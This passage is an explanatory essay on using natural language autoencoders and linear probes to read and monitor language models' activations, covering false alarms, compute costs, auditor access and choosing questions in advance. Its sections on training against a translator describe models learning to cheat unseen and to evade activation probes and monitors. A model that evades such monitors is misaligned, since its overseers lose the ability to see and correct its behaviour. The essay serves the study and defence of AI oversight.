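Translators are better suited to investigating selected transcripts than to monitoring all of them. An investigator usually starts with a transcript that already looks odd, which is more likely than most to contain a problem. The decoded text also needs only to suggest an explanation, because the investigator can then test it.

When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the decoded text suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The explanation didn't depend on every decoded detail being true, because the training data supported it independently.

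A continuous alarm has to classify every transcript, usually with one threshold for all of them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares descriptions only within each conversation, which effectively allows a different threshold for each one. Whether a single threshold would work is still unknown.

Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if acting on an alarm takes little effort, such as having the model try again. In the 1 percent example, a developer would have to regenerate about a quarter of all responses to replace three-quarters of the unfaithful ones. If a person reviewed all 2,550 alarms, they would find nothing wrong in 2,475 of them.

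### Computing costs and access to activations

Decoding 50 activations from each of a million transcripts a day, at about 500 tokens per description, would generate 25 billion tokens daily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to decode every token during reinforcement learning, but think linear probes might scale that far. A linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications to process an activation of 4,096 numbers, roughly a billionth as many as an 8-billion-parameter NLA needs to write a description.

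Developers can save compute by running probes on every transcript and decoding only the flagged ones, as Anthropic did during Mythos 5's later training. But then they never decode transcripts whose problems the probes weren't built to detect.

Outside auditors can't run this check on a closed model themselves, because only the developer has the model's activations. The developer could decode them on an auditor's behalf, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's choice of translator, layer and tokens. Running the transcript through an open model would only produce the open model's activations. Developers can share a chain of thought much more easily, because it is text.

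### Training a model against the translator

If a developer penalized a model whenever the decoded text mentioned cheating, the model might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to represent cheating in a way the translator misses. Either way, the decoded text would mention cheating less often, so it could no longer show which had happened.

*Neural Chameleons* (2025) provides evidence of this risk for simpler monitors. It reports that language models fine-tuned to evade activation probes can also learn to evade monitors they never encountered in training. Translators may be harder to evade than probes, but training can clearly shape activations to evade some monitors.

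The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers use a chain-of-thought monitor to find and repair training environments that reward cheating, they could, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't catch. The same could happen if developers used decoded text to choose which environments to repair or which version of a model to release.

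The safest policy is to keep at least one translator out of training decisions and use it only for audits. Given the secret-word results, a translator trained on an earlier version of the model would be a sensible choice. NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target, but an older translator could miss a concept that the newer model represents differently.

### Questions chosen in advance

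A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect, and usually needs labelled examples of it. For a known concern, such as whether a model has already settled on its answer, a probe takes less compute than a translator and is currently at least as accurate. An activation oracle can take a new question without further training, but someone still has to think of the question.

Researchers can use an NLA without first deciding what to look for, so its output can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, as it did with the Russian replies. They can then use a probe to search for that possibility at scale.

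In the piano tuner example, an auditor might train a probe to detect whether the model is deferring to the user. If the model had instead taken its estimate from an imperfectly recalled figure for another city, the probe would miss this, but an NLA's output might mention the city. The auditor could then test whether the figure affected the estimate. If it did, a probe for borrowed figures could check the remaining transcripts with very little compute.
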